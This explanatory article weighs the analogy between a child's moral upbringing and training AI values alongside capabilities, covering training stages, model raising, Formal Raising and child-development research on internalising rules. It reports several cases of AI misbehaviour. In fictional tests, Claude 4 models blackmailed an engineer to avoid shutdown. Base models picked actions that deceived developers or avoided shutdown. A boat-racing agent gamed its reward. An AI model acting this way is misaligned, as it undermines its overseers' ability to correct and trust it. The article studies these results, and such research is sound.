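# Raising AI Like a Child: The Analogy Between Moral Upbringing and Training Values Alongside Capabilities

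## How language models are trained and what interleaving changes

Some AI safety researchers use the analogy of raising a child to argue about the order in which AI systems should learn things. A child learns right and wrong along with speech, counting and everything else. AI developers usually build a capable system first and then train it to behave well. Advocates of the analogy argue that this order leaves the system's values superficial, and that developers should teach values alongside abilities, a practice called interleaved safety training. One far-reaching version, model raising, would redesign the training text so that the system learns values along with knowledge from the start.

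The argument mainly concerns large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. Judging it requires knowing something about children and about how these programs learn.

### One step of learning

A language model is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable numbers inside it, its weights. The function takes in a stretch of text and returns a probability for every token that might come next, a token being a word or a piece of one. Training compares these probabilities with real text. The measure of error, the loss, is

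L(θ) = −(1/N) Σ log p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁; θ)

Here θ stands for all the model's weights, xₜ for the actual token at position t, and N for the number of tokens. The loss is low when the model gives high probability to the tokens that appear in the text. Suppose the text runs "The boy broke the vase and said he was", the next token is "sorry", and the model gives "sorry" a probability of 0.20. The loss on that token is −ln 0.20, or about 1.61. If the model had given it a probability of 0.90, the loss would have been about 0.11.

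Gradient descent then changes the weights a little so that the loss falls:

θ′ = θ − η ∇L(θ)

The gradient, ∇L(θ), gives the rate at which the loss would rise if each weight were increased slightly. Subtracting it moves every weight in the direction that lowers the loss. The learning rate, η, is a small number that sets the step size. In the example, the step raises the model's score for "sorry" in proportion to 1 − 0.20 and lowers the score of every other token in proportion to the probability the model gave it. The correction is therefore large when the model gave the correct token a low probability, and close to zero when it gave that token a high one.

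The formula has no term for approval. If the author had written that the boy said he was "glad", the same step would have made the model more likely to predict "glad".

Real training repeats the step on a very large scale. In *K2-Horizon* (2026), the K2 Team at Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence reports that pretraining the largest of its open models took 450,000 steps, each averaging the loss over about 34 million tokens, at a peak learning rate of 0.00014. The team used AdamW, a refinement of gradient descent that keeps running averages of past gradients. Every later stage of training adjusts the same weights. No weights are set aside for values, and training on new material can damage what the model learned before, which researchers call forgetting.

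### Pretraining, midtraining and post-training

Pretraining is the first and by far the largest stage. The model starts from random weights and learns to predict the next token across web pages, code, mathematics, scientific papers and text in many languages. It gains most of its knowledge and command of language at this stage. Much of the text can be synthetic, meaning that other models produced it, as with about 10 trillion tokens of the K2 Team's pretraining data.

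Midtraining keeps the same objective as pretraining but uses a smaller body of selected text, heavy in reasoning, code, long documents and instructions. Developers often also extend the length of text the model can take in at once. The term has no standard definition, according to *Midtraining Bridges Pretraining and Posttraining Distributions* (2025), which uses it for any phase between pretraining and post-training, normally shorter than pretraining and longer than post-training. At the end of midtraining the developer has a base model, which continues text and does not yet act as an assistant.

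Post-training turns the base model into an assistant, usually by combining several methods. In supervised fine-tuning, the model still predicts tokens, but the text now consists of example conversations and worked tasks. In preference tuning, the model is given two replies to the same request, and the update favours the better one. In reinforcement learning, the model produces its own attempts, a program or another model scores them, and the update makes high-scoring behaviour more probable. The order varies. Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025), in *Olmo 3*, used fine-tuning, then preference tuning, then reinforcement learning. For their largest model, the K2 Team first ran reinforcement learning on five separate copies of the model, then merged the copies and fine-tuned the result.

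That largest K2-Horizon model was trained on 15.1 trillion tokens in pretraining, about 1.9 trillion in midtraining and 330 billion in supervised fine-tuning, or roughly 87, 11 and 2 per cent of the total. This total excludes reinforcement learning because the K2 Team report it in days (4.7, against 8.6 for fine-tuning). The proportions differ in other models. The figures in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (2026) put post-training at under 1 per cent of the tokens for both the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 and a small model called SmolLM3, and midtraining at about 2 per cent for Olmo 3 and 28 per cent for SmolLM3.

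Token counts somewhat understate the effort put into the last stage. Ettinger and colleagues spent about 9 of 56 days on post-training their 32-billion-parameter model, though they spent part of that time repeating runs with different settings.

### Values late in training, and values already there

Developers have traditionally trained values in post-training, and critics call the result shallow because fairly small pushes undo it. *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?* (Sam, Goyal and colleagues, 2026) describes three weaknesses. Safety training often affects little beyond the first few tokens of a reply, so a model that gets past its opening refusal may go on to give the harmful answer. Further fine-tuning on harmless material can wear the refusals away, and adversarial prompts get around them. *Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard and colleagues, 2026) adds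 that models resist later training and slide back towards tendencies they acquired in pretraining, a finding known as alignment elasticity. In fictional tests, Anthropic's Claude 4 models sometimes blackmailed an engineer to avoid being shut down. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) attributes this mostly to gaps in the safety training, the great majority of which consisted of ordinary chats without agentic tool use. All this is good evidence that late value training, as developers have practised it, is weak. It is harder to say whether the lateness causes the weakness, since the training has also been brief and, in Claude 4's case, narrow.

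The elasticity objection correctly assumes that pretraining leaves tendencies a model can slide back to. Novels, court reports, sermons, advice columns and forum quarrels are full of people praising, blaming and excusing one another, and a model cannot predict such text well without learning much about what people approve of. Anthropic's *Claude’s Constitution* (2026), which sets out the values the company wants its models to have, observes that Claude draws on human concepts by default because of the human text in its training. However, a base model has something more like a repertoire than a conscience. It can continue a sermon or a threatening letter, depending on which it is given.

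Tice and colleagues measured part of this repertoire. They trained models of 6.9 billion parameters from scratch and, before any post-training, told them that they were AI assistants and gave them scenarios with two possible actions, one of them misaligned (such as deceiving the developers or avoiding shutdown). A model trained on ordinary web text picked the misaligned action 45 per cent of the time on the main set of questions and 40 per cent on a second set. For a model trained on the same text minus most of its discussion of AI, the figures were 31 and 22 per cent. Choosing at random would give 50 per cent, so the 45 per cent figure should not be read as a settled preference for misconduct. The difference between the two models is more informative, because the researchers changed only the training text.

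Anthropic's researchers saw a related effect in a finished product, Claude Sonnet 4, which misbehaved considerably more often in a test scenario when the AI in the story had a name other than Claude. Kutasov and colleagues suggest that the model then treats the prompt as the start of a dramatic story and reverts to what it learned in pretraining about how AIs behave in such stories, many of which are science fiction. Post-training had improved the conduct of the Claude persona more than that of the other characters the model can portray.

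Developers cannot keep pretraining free of values and add them later, because the training corpus already has moral content. Teaching values early therefore means deliberately selecting or adding to that content instead of taking it as it is.

### Earlier, mixed and more

"Interleaving" can mean at least three changes to a training run: teaching values earlier, mixing value material with capability material instead of keeping them in separate blocks, and using more value material. People who recommend interleaving often have all three in mind, and the changes tend to occur together in practice, but a developer can make each one without the others. The table shows four imaginary training runs of 1,000 billion tokens each.

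| Schedule | Position of the value text (billions of tokens into the run) | Average position | Mixed with other text? | Value text in total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Late block | 990 to 1,000 | 995 | No | 10 billion |
| Middle block | 495 to 505 | 500 | No | 10 billion |
| Thin spread | 0 to 1,000 | 500 | Yes | 10 billion |
| Double spread | 0 to 1,000 | 500 | Yes | 20 billion |

Comparing the late block with the middle block tests timing alone. The middle block and the thin spread have the same amount of value text at the same average position, so a difference between them comes from mixing. The thin spread and the double spread differ in amount, although the extra 10 billion tokens also displace 10 billion tokens of other text unless the run gets longer. If the double spread produces a better-behaved model than the late block, a researcher cannot tell whether timing, mixing or quantity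 caused the improvement. That result may still be useful to a developer who only wants a better model and can copy the whole method, but it provides little evidence about the comparison with childhood.

Average position is also only one way to define "early". The thin spread starts at the first token of training, while the middle block starts later, and that difference would matter a great deal if first exposure had a special effect.

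In actual experiments, starting safety training earlier can also mean doing more of it. Sam and colleagues trained models of 1.7 billion parameters on 600 billion tokens, introducing safety material at the start, after 20 per cent of the run, or after 60 per cent, and continuing it to the end. The earliest start gave a model 600 billion tokens of training on the safety mixture, while the latest gave it 240 billion. The researchers acknowledge that the amount varied with the starting point. If the earliest start does best on some test, the reason could be that the model had two and a half times as much exposure as the one that started last.

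Tice and colleagues also compared models with identical post-training, some of which had seen about 5.5 billion tokens of synthetic text about well-behaved AIs during pretraining and midtraining. The design suits their question of whether writing about AI affects how AI behaves. It is less suited to testing the effect of timing, because the added text is both earlier and much more plentiful than the safety fine-tuning. The fine-tuning stage used about 4 billion tokens, and 150,000 of its 2.15 million conversations were safety examples. If those examples are of average length, the added text contains roughly twenty times as many tokens as they do.

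The learning rate is a less obvious complication. The K2 Team held it at its peak through pretraining, lowered it to a tenth of the peak during midtraining, and kept it there until the last part of fine-tuning, when they lowered it further. The same page of moral instruction would therefore move the weights about ten times as far per step in pretraining as in fine-tuning, regardless of whether the model is "young". A careful test of timing has to control for this as well, or at least report it.

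### What developers do in 2026

The public documents of 2026 mostly describe the traditional sequence. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, dated 24 July, states that post-training follows pretraining and aims at an assistant whose behaviour fits the values in the company's constitution. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, dated 1 September, has almost the same sentence. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, Mowshowitz (2026) reviewed the system card for the next release, in November, and found no meaningful difference in the summary of training.

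Kutasov and colleagues describe that stage at Anthropic in more detail. They first train a base model on synthetic discussions of the constitution and stories in which AIs behave well, all written in the style of pretraining text. They then train it on example conversations, and finally with reinforcement learning in varied environments. Anthropic has applied these techniques to every production model since Claude Opus 4.5. The model sees the synthetic documents before it learns to be an assistant, which is earlier than in the older practice, but only slightly, because it already has its general knowledge. The amount of text can be small. One set of stories in the experiments had about 30 million tokens, fewer than the K2 Team's largest model processed in a single pretraining step.

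In open models, value training can come late and still be mixed with other training. The safety examples in Olmo 3's fine-tuning data, which Tice and colleagues reused, sit among conversations about science, general chat and following instructions. They make up about 7 per cent of the conversations, and about 10 per cent of the pairs in the preference tuning that follows. They deal mostly with misuse, such as requests for dangerous information or toxic language, and much less with the model's own honesty or its attitude to power.

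Developers already follow the sequence less strictly when training abilities. *K2-Horizon* reports that records of models acting as agents, once typical post-training material, were added at the start of midtraining, and that the pretraining corpus itself included text in the style of fine-tuning examples. Ettinger and colleagues also put instructions and examples of step-by-step reasoning into midtraining to prepare the model for post-training.

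## The argument that AI should be raised like a child

Developers already spread some capability training across the whole training run. The argument for doing the same with values rests largely on a comparison with childhood that predates the term "artificial intelligence".

### Turing's child machine

In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, the mathematician Alan Turing (1950) asked how to build a machine that could pass for a human in written conversation. He estimated that sixty people would need about fifty years to write the program by hand, even if they threw nothing away, so he looked for a quicker method. He reasoned that an adult mind comes from its state at birth, its education, and its other experience, so a builder could write a program that simulates a child's mind and then teach it. Turing hoped that the program would be short because a child's brain was like a new notebook,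 with "rather little mechanism, and lots of blank sheets". He expected teaching it to take about as much work as teaching a human child. If the first child machine learned badly, the experimenter would change it and try again. This process would resemble evolution but would be faster, because an experimenter can trace the cause of a weakness.

Turing's account of teaching anticipates much of modern practice. Rewards and punishments make the behaviour that came just before them more or less likely to recur, as in reinforcement learning. Turing thought they could be only part of an education because they carry so little information. A child who had to discover the text of a poem by guessing, with a blow for every wrong guess, "would probably feel very sore indeed". The teacher also needs what he called "unemotional" channels, such as language. In this passage Turing rejects the view that education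 is only rewards and punishments, although *The Possibility of Artificial Intelligence Becoming a Subject and the Alignment Problem* (Mossakowski and Grass, 2026) criticises him for holding it. Pretraining is a good example of an unemotional channel because it supplies the correct next token at every position, whereas reinforcement learning may supply a single score for a long attempt.

Turing meant the education to produce intelligence, which would be tested through conversation, and he made no argument about values. He did consider building in a system of logic that would make the machine act automatically on a teacher's order once it classed the order as well established. Given the order "Do your homework now", the machine would start its homework. Obedience in that design comes mainly from how the machine is built rather than from its upbringing. He also remarked that learned processes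 never give a completely certain result, because "if they did they could not be unlearnt". This uncertainty applies to good conduct as much as to arithmetic, and it is what later advocates of raising AI most want to reduce.

### Model raising

The moral version of the idea is recent. In *From Model Training to Model Raising*, Aydin, Cyron and colleagues (2025) argue that developers train abilities first and values second mainly for historical reasons. Early models were weak, so the urgent task was to make them stronger. Once models became powerful, developers kept the same procedure and added corrections at the end, which Aydin and colleagues compare to "putting lipstick on a pig". They propose redesigning the pretraining corpus instead, and sketch five elements of the new one.

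The first is a first-person perspective. A model trained on an ordinary corpus learns to imitate any of its many authors. Aydin and colleagues would instead present every text as something that one continuing narrator perceives. Their sample begins "Today I'm reading *Moby Dick*. Let's start: 'Call me Ishmael.'" They hope the model will develop a default "I" to which its knowledge, skills and values are all attached, making it harder to use the knowledge against the values. However, the model would still mostly be predicting Melville's prose in such a document, and Ishmael also says "I", so it is unclear whether the framing would form one character.

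The narrator should also learn facts through lived experience. In the sample text, the narrator reads about the life of a researcher who faked results, and notices that each lie required another and that the fraud eventually ruined the researcher's reputation and damaged public trust in research. Aydin and colleagues also imagine replacing a dry encyclopaedia entry with a kind grandfather who teaches sustainable forestry and works in lessons about stewardship. This approach mixes moral and factual lessons very thoroughly, because both can appear in the same sentence.

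The third element is social interaction. The narrator takes part in scripted conversations as a student, friend or family member, and the model learns to predict the script as it would any other text. In the sample, a grandfather says "If you're kind to others, they'll be kind to you", and the narrator agrees that this makes sense. This is an odd moral lesson because it recommends kindness for what it brings in return. A pupil who learned only this would have a reason to stop being kind whenever others did not return the kindness, which is closer to compliance than to internalisation. The content of the rewritten text may matter as much as when the model reads it.

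Developers usually shuffle the training corpus, but Aydin and colleagues want to order it from simple to complex. They would put plain definitions of honesty early in training, historical cases of corruption and its consequences in the middle, and ethical dilemmas in journalism, medicine and law towards the end.

Finally, they want an early commitment to values, so that the text reflects one chosen set of values from the first token. They give no separate sample for this element because it follows from the other four. They worry that by the end of ordinary pretraining "the window for deep, robust alignment" (the match between an AI system's goals and what people want) "may already have closed", but they do not show that such a window exists.

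A developer who adopted all five elements would change the timing, mixing and amount of value text, as well as the narrator, wording and order of everything else. This would make it even harder to trace an improvement to one cause.

No team could rewrite a whole corpus by hand, so Aydin and colleagues would give the job to an existing language model that has had conventional value training. They accept that such a model is easy to subvert, but argue that malicious users do most of the subverting, and a teacher model working in isolation would never encounter them. The teacher would write text that conveys both its knowledge and its values, and a new student model would learn only from that text. Ideally, the student would know as much as the teacher and have a steadier character.

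The scale of this plan is no longer far-fetched, given how much synthetic text the K2 Team used in pretraining. The assumption about isolation is less secure, because the blackmail tests with Claude 4 showed that conventionally trained models can go wrong without anyone jailbreaking them. Rewriting textbooks is a much tamer task than those tests, but the student could still inherit any systematic fault in the teacher's values and, if the method worked, would hold it more firmly than the teacher did.

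Aydin and colleagues concede several drawbacks. Rewriting the corpus takes effort, the developer has to choose a set of values before training starts, and nobody knows how to state values to a machine unambiguously. They reply that the text can convey values implicitly, just as children can become decent people without being able to recite the rules they follow. A raised model would also adapt less easily to new roles, which matters to companies that build many products on one base model. They answer that a product which a cunning prompt can redirect had little value to begin with, and that a base model without chosen values is hardly neutral. They add that model raising might well not solve the alignment problem alone, but could serve as an extra layer of protection.

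Aydin and colleagues published the essay in January 2026 as an opinion article in the computing magazine *Communications of the ACM*. They describe it as "food for thought", and it reports no experiment.

### Formal Raising

A developer who teaches values through stories has no direct way to inspect what the model has learned. Drechsler and Plump (2026), in *Formal Raising*, published in October, propose to add formal verification, a family of mathematical checks that engineers use on computer hardware. They write selected values as properties that a program can test. An ethical model is then a set

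E = {(Pᵢ, πᵢ, hᵢ)}

where Pᵢ is a property such as truthfulness, πᵢ is its priority, and hᵢ records whether it is a hard rule. For a possible action a, the value vᵢ(a) is 1 if the action violates Pᵢ and 0 if it does not. The number of violations at priority level Π is

V_Π(a) = Σ vᵢ(a), summed over the properties with πᵢ = Π

The program compares two actions at the highest priority level where their violation counts differ, and selects the one with fewer violations at that level.

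Suppose an attacker asks where someone is. A truthful answer violates the rule against endangering a life, which has priority 100 in the sample settings, while a false answer violates truthfulness, which has priority 50. Only the truthful answer has a violation at 100, so the program ranks the lie higher. This requires no explicit exception for lies that save lives, and the program still records the lie as a violation. The priorities express only an order, so violations at 50, 40 and 30 together cannot outweigh a single one at 90. If two actions tie at every level, the program reports that the ethical model gives no basis for choosing between them. Drechsler and Plump suggest using such ties to find gaps in the teaching material.

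Writing values down this way makes strange consequences easier to find. In the sample settings, non-discrimination is a hard rule and protection of life is not. The program checks hard rules first, so it would choose an action that endangers a life over a discriminatory action that saves one. A developer can find and fix this flaw in a short table, but could miss it in trillions of tokens of stories.

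The guarantee is narrow because a proof holds only for the chosen specification and model of the world. The program receives a list of true-or-false statements, such as whether an action would manipulate someone, and cannot check them against the conversation. Another component makes these classifications, which involve a large part of moral judgement. If it wrongly classes a manipulative message as harmless, the program will reach a decision that is formally correct but wrong in practice.

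Drechsler and Plump wrote a small demonstration program in C but did not train a model. They outline how the program's verdicts could be used in training, for instance as labelled examples or as part of the training objective. Formal Raising therefore helps with stating and auditing values, but provides no evidence yet that values taught early last longer.

### Caregiving as a model for alignment

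The developmental psychologist Alison Gopnik argues in *A Very Human Answer to One of AI's Deepest Dilemmas* (2023) that humans have always had an alignment problem, because every generation has to bring up new, autonomous, intelligent beings. Caregivers pass on their values and give children a protected setting in which to experiment and invent their own goals. Gopnik thinks this freedom is essential because each generation faces a somewhat different world. A successful upbringing can therefore produce an adult who changes or rejects some of what their parents taught.

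Model raising has a different aim. Aydin and colleagues want models that "couldn't even function without adhering to their baked-in values". By Gopnik's standard, a person like that would have missed an important part of growing up. A developer may have good reasons to prefer values fixed this firmly in a machine, but ordinary upbringing does not produce them, so the analogy with children gives less support for model raising.

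Parents have also had different aims in raising children. In Human Centered's *Developing AI Like Raising Kids*, a podcast conversation with Gopnik, the science fiction writer Ted Chiang says that parents who are determined to make a child turn out a certain way rob the child of autonomy. He adds that this is a contemporary view and that for most of history people judged parents by other standards. Advice to raise AI like a child is therefore incomplete unless it specifies the kind of upbringing.

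Neither speaker thought existing systems were suitable candidates. Chiang compared them to thermostats, and Gopnik described them as extracting statistical patterns from data. In a talk that the John Templeton Foundation reported, Gopnik called language models a cultural technology, like writing and printing. She said a system that could explore the external world by itself, and revise its thinking as a result, would be more like the autonomous intelligence of a two-year-old. Her description fits pretraining on stored text better than reinforcement learning, where a model acts and the consequences change its weights. Still, she offers caregiving as a guide to future agents, and her view gives little support to raising present models as children.

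The cognitive scientist Tom Griffiths draws the parallel more directly. In a passage from Brian Christian's *The Alignment Problem*, quoted in Goodreads' *The Alignment Problem Quotes*, he treats parenthood as "a kind of proof of concept" for alignment, because people do manage to instil values in new intelligences that will eventually take over from them. This is a fair argument that alignment is possible for at least one kind of learner. It does not show which part of parenthood instils the values, and in every successful case the learner has been a human child.

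Griffiths also tells a story, which Christian (2025) repeats in *Computational Frameworks for Human Care*, about praising his daughter for sweeping up crumbs. She tipped the dustpan back onto the floor so that she could sweep them up again and earn more praise. Christian compares this to an AI agent that was supposed to win a boat race but drove in circles forever collecting bonus items. He concludes that parents use incentives as a short-term tactic to serve broader aims, and that incentives are not the foundation of care. If he is right, conventional value training could be weak partly because it relies heavily on reward, and doing the same training earlier would not fix that.

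In *Care, Human Enfeeblement, and the Existential Implications of AGI*, Rousse (2026) writes that Christian compares alignment to caregiving in two ways. Developers resemble parents because they want to produce an agent that can act on its own in a changing world, and AI systems may become caretakers of humans. Geoffrey Hinton also puts the machine in the parent's place when he proposes that machines should relate to people as a mother does to her child (discussed in *An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal*, 2026). Only the comparison of developers to parents bears on the order of training.

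Mossakowski and Grass base a programme on that comparison, which they call "autonomy-supporting parenting". Developers would guide an AI closely at first, gradually let it make more decisions, and use dialogue and negotiation, with the aim that it internalises its values. For example, they would include the AI's own preferences in the reward function used to train it. Mossakowski and Grass are mainly concerned with who holds authority as the system develops, so a developer could adopt much of the programme without changing the pretraining corpus.

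### The argument and what would count against it

The case for raising AI like a child can be written as four premises and a conclusion:

1. Children acquire values while they acquire competence.
2. This is part of the reason why adults' values are stable and govern how they use their abilities.
3. Neural networks resemble children in whatever makes premise 2 true.
4. Present models acquire most of their competence first and their values late.

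Therefore, values trained throughout will bind a model's capabilities more firmly than values added at the end.

Premise 1 is the easiest to accept, since children learn about right and wrong during the same years they learn to talk and count. Evidence that most moral learning happens after a child is competent, or that the important values are inborn, would count against it. Christian cites research in which children of eighteen months spontaneously helped an adult who could not reach an object, several years before children can pass a standard test of understanding other people's beliefs. He takes this helpfulness to be more or less hardwired. To the extent that he is right, the word "acquire" overstates the role of upbringing.

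Premise 2 is a causal claim, and it is hard to test in ordinary childhoods because no society provides a comparison group of children raised to full competence before being taught any values. The evidence therefore has to be indirect. If adopted children who grew up in the same household were no more alike in their values than strangers, early teaching at home would seem to have little lasting effect. The premise would also be weaker if values that people acquire as adults, through religious conversion or professional training, governed their conduct just as firmly as values learned in childhood. It also assumes that adults' values control how they use their abilities, and each skilled fraudster who had a normal childhood is slight evidence against that assumption.

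Properly assessing premise 3 requires knowing why premise 2 is true, if it is. Early lessons may last because later learning builds on them, or because values become so entangled with knowledge that it is hard to change either alone. Aydin and colleagues hope for roughly this entanglement from the first-person corpus. Both explanations could apply to a neural network that is unlike a child in every other way. But if upbringing works through attachment to particular people or an inborn wish for their approval, advocates face the "detached lever" objection, that copying what parents do achieves little in a learner without the inner mechanisms that respond to it. Experiments could also count against premise 3 directly, by showing that further training erases early and late values equally easily.

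Premise 4 needs rewording, because base models already have some moral structure. *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* (2026) compares seven base models with their post-trained versions. In all seven base models, internal activity distinguished language relating to each of five moral foundations, the broad areas of concern in one psychological theory of morality. The threshold was low (0.55, where guessing scores 0.5), and a model can distinguish kindness from cruelty without favouring kindness. But the structure existed before post-training modified it. Aydin and colleagues themselves say that pretraining instils whatever values are implicit in the data.

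A more accurate premise would be that models first acquire values nobody chose, and learn the chosen ones later. This version arguably helps the argument. If values stick when they are learned alongside abilities, the unchosen values should stick too. The finding that models slide back towards tendencies from pretraining is consistent with this.

Another difficulty is deciding which stage of training corresponds to childhood. Aydin and colleagues treat pretraining as the upbringing. Mossakowski and Grass compare pretraining and the network's architecture to the structure that nature gives a child, and alignment training to socialisation by family and school. On their mapping, a base model is more like a newborn, and developers who train values afterwards already follow the human order. The analogy cannot settle which mapping is right, but only Aydin and colleagues' mapping gives developers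 a reason to change pretraining.

Even if all the premises hold, binding capabilities more firmly to values helps only if the values are good. Training that makes values hard for an attacker to remove may also make them hard for a developer to correct. Parents face less of this risk because children can later revise what they learned, and because one family's mistakes do not spread to millions of others.

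### Evidence or a source of hypotheses

People can use the comparison with childhood as evidence that early value training will work, or as a source of ideas to test. It is evidence only if premises 2 and 3 are true. In a footnote, Aydin and colleagues cautiously lean toward treating it as evidence. They warn against relying too much on human intuitions, but point out that humans are the only example anyone has of aligning an organism with general intelligence. Although there have been billions of children, they all have human brains, so even a perfect understanding of childhood would leave open what happens to a very different kind of learner.

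The analogy can be a useful source of hypotheses even if neural networks turn out to be quite unlike children. Mossakowski and Grass, following the philosopher Max Black, hold that metaphors can transfer structure from one domain to another without assuming anything about an AI's real mental states. They predict that systems developed on their principles will be more stable, less prone to deception and to gaming their rewards, and better at decisions that neither training data nor written rules cover. Developers can test these predictions without first agreeing on what kind of thing an AI is.

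Model raising could be tested in a similar way. A researcher could train two models on the same text with the same learning rates, one in shuffled order and one from simple to complex, then train both further on harmless material and measure how quickly each loses its good conduct. If the ordered model lost it just as fast, that would count against scaffolding for networks, however well it works in schools. If the ordered model kept it longer, developers would have a practical reason to order their text, but the cause would still be unclear. The order that Aydin and colleagues suggest puts the hardest ethical material last, so the ordered model might do better simply because it had read that material more recently.

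## How children come to hold moral rules as their own

The first premise of the argument for raising AI like a child is that children acquire values while they acquire competence. But a child can obey a rule without having acquired the value behind it. Psychologists distinguish compliance, which is following a rule because of the consequences of breaking it, from internalisation, which is coming to hold the rule as one's own and so following it even when unobserved and unrewarded. People who want AI systems to have values from the start hope for something like internalisation, so the relevant evidence is about when and how children internalise rules.

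### A child alone with a forbidden toy

Suppose a mother tells her three-year-old not to touch the toys on a shelf, and the child leaves them alone while she is in the room. Then she goes out and shuts the door. If the child walks straight to the shelf, the earlier restraint depended on her being there. If the child looks at the toys, says "no touch" and finds something else to do, the child has started to follow the rule without her there.

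Kochanska, Coy and Murray (2001), in *The Development of Self-Regulation in the First Four Years of Life*, measured how far children had internalised their mother's prohibition. The mother forbade the child to touch some attractive toys, asked the child to do a dull sorting task, and left the room for eight minutes. After one minute an unfamiliar woman came in, played with three of the toys for a minute, and left. The researchers coded the child's behaviour in five-second segments. Children scored higher on internalisation if they played with the toys less, looked without touching, and held out longer before giving in.

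A high score can have other causes. Some children find the toys boring, some are afraid that their mother will find out, and some are good at stopping themselves. *Development of directed global inhibition, competitive inhibition and behavioural inhibition* describes a similar task for infants of 10 and 16 months, in which an experimenter says "don't touch" and times how long the infant waits, up to 30 seconds. The researchers used it purely as a test of inhibition, and a 10-month-old who waits is probably not following a moral principle. Kochanska and colleagues counted how often each child paid attention to the toys while the mother was present, and used this to adjust for boredom. Fear and self-control are harder to adjust for because they may be part of how internalisation works.

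Another version puts more pressure on the child. *Children's representations of parents account for multifinality in outcomes of parental control* describes a guessing game in which children aged four and a half had to name animals hidden under scarves without peeking and using only one fingertip to touch them. The experimenter then left for three minutes. The children could win the prize only by breaking the rules.

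None of these rules is moral in the ordinary sense, since touching a toy or lifting a scarf hurts nobody. The tests measure whether a child keeps an adult's rule when the adult is absent. The main theories differ on whether children treat rules about harm in the same way.

### Stages, domains and discipline

The Swiss psychologist Jean Piaget, in *The Moral Judgment of the Child* (1932), described a shift from one kind of morality to another as children grow up. Young children treat rules as fixed by adults and judge an act by the damage it causes. They may say that a boy who broke fifteen cups by accident was naughtier than a boy who broke one while sneaking jam. Older children treat rules as agreements that people can change, and they give more weight to intention. Piaget thought that dealing with other children as equals contributed more to this shift than instruction by parents.

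Lawrence Kohlberg, an American psychologist, extended the scheme to six stages in three levels. At the first level people reason about avoiding punishment and then about fair exchange. At the second they reason about the approval of others and then about keeping social order. At the third they appeal to a social contract and finally to universal principles. A person's stage depends on their reasons, not their choice, so people at the same stage can disagree about Kohlberg's best-known dilemma, whether a man should steal a drug to save his dying wife. *Cultivating conscience* attributes to Kohlberg the view that the ability to deliberate morally does not fully emerge until late adolescence. If that ability were the whole of morality, children would become competent before they became moral, which would undermine the first premise.

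Later researchers found more moral competence in young children than either theory predicted. Preschoolers do tend to judge by outcomes, as Piaget observed. But Margoni and Surian (2016), in *Explaining the U-Shaped Development of Intent-Based Moral Judgments*, point to studies in which infants seem to take intentions into account. They argue that children have this competence from infancy, but that preschoolers fail to show it because their executive function (the control of attention and impulses) is immature. Their argument depends on the infant studies, some of which have not held up well.

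Elliot Turiel's domain theory holds that children distinguish moral rules from social conventions from early on. Moral rules concern harm, fairness or rights, while conventions concern things like what to wear or how to address a teacher. Researchers test whether children make this distinction by asking if an act would be all right if the teacher allowed it, or at a school with no rule against it. Children tend to say that a teacher could permit pyjamas in class but that hitting would still be wrong. According to *Cultivating conscience*, children of three and four consistently judge hitting another child to be wrong across situations. *A Developmental Perspective on the Origins of Morality in Infancy* reports that by their fourth birthday most children judge what people are obligated to do based on welfare, rights and fairness.

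Families may treat the two kinds of rule differently well before that. In *Mothers' Insistence when Prohibiting Infants from Harming Others in Everyday Interactions*, infants obeyed at once in 59 per cent of situations where their mother tried to stop them from harming someone. The figures were 42 per cent when she was protecting the infant from danger and 46 per cent when she had a practical reason, such as avoiding a mess. The gap remained when the mother did not physically intervene. Because these are observations of ordinary home life, they cannot show whether the infants cared more about harm or heard more urgency in their mother's voice.

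Martin Hoffman distinguished three ways parents correct a child: power assertion (force, threats and loss of privileges), withdrawal of affection, and inductive discipline, in which the parent explains how the act affected someone else. A parent might say, "He's crying because you knocked down the tower he worked on." In Hoffman's theory, the explanation directs the child's attention to the other person's distress. Most children already tend to share that distress, and once they see that they caused it, their sympathy becomes guilt. Some firmness helps because it makes the child listen, but too much makes the child think about the coming punishment instead of the victim. After many such episodes, the child remembers the connection between the act and the harm but forgets who pointed it out, so the rule feels like the child's own.

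For designing a training corpus, Hoffman's account implies that the content of a correction and the learner's existing capacity for empathy matter most. Teaching early helps only because it provides more episodes of correction.

### Willing and half-hearted obedience

Grazyna Kochanska distinguished two kinds of compliance. In committed compliance, the child eagerly takes up the parent's request as if it were the child's own plan, like a toddler who trots from one pile of toys to the next and claps when the basket is full. In situational compliance, the child cooperates but needs constant prompting, like a toddler who puts a block away only when reminded, then starts playing with the next. Kochanska and colleagues regard committed compliance as an early form of internalisation, whereas Piaget and Kohlberg saw compliance as unrelated to it.

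Researchers followed 108 children in Iowa from 14 to 45 months of age. Mothers asked them to leave attractive toys alone and, separately, to tidy up a large spill of toys. Observers coded the children's behaviour in 30-second segments. The table gives the average percentage of segments in which children showed each kind of compliance. In most of the remaining segments, children refused or evaded the request in some way.

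| Age | Forbidden toys, committed | Forbidden toys, situational | Tidying up, committed | Tidying up, situational |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14 months | 40 | 9 | 14 | 14 |
| 22 months | 78 | 9 | 21 | 27 |
| 33 months | 90 | 4 | 21 | 31 |
| 45 months | 85 | 4 | 29 | 32 |

Children learned to refrain much sooner than they learned to keep at a chore. Those who willingly left the toys alone were also no more likely than others to tidy up willingly, apart from a weak link in one comparison at 14 months.

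The researchers then compared this behaviour with what the children did when left alone. Of 24 correlations between committed compliance and internalisation, 12 were positive and statistically significant. For example, committed compliance at 22 months correlated at 0.37 with leaving the toys alone at 33 months, which is respectable for toddlers but explains only about 14 per cent of the variation. Situational compliance had no significant positive correlations with internalisation and two negative ones. The links were also specific to the task, so children who willingly tidied up or left the toys alone tended to keep doing that same task when alone.

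Kochanska and Aksan (2006), in *Children's Conscience and Self-Regulation*, drew together three such longitudinal studies of roughly 100 families each. They describe conscience as having an emotional part (mainly guilt), a behavioural part and a cognitive part. Children differ reliably in the emotional and behavioural parts before their second birthday, while moral understanding comes later. Guilt and good conduct are moderately correlated, and both are moderately stable over time. Yet in one analysis of children in their third and fourth years, these general traits explained less than half the variation in any single test. Young children seem to have a general disposition to follow rules, but much of what they do still depends on which rule it is.

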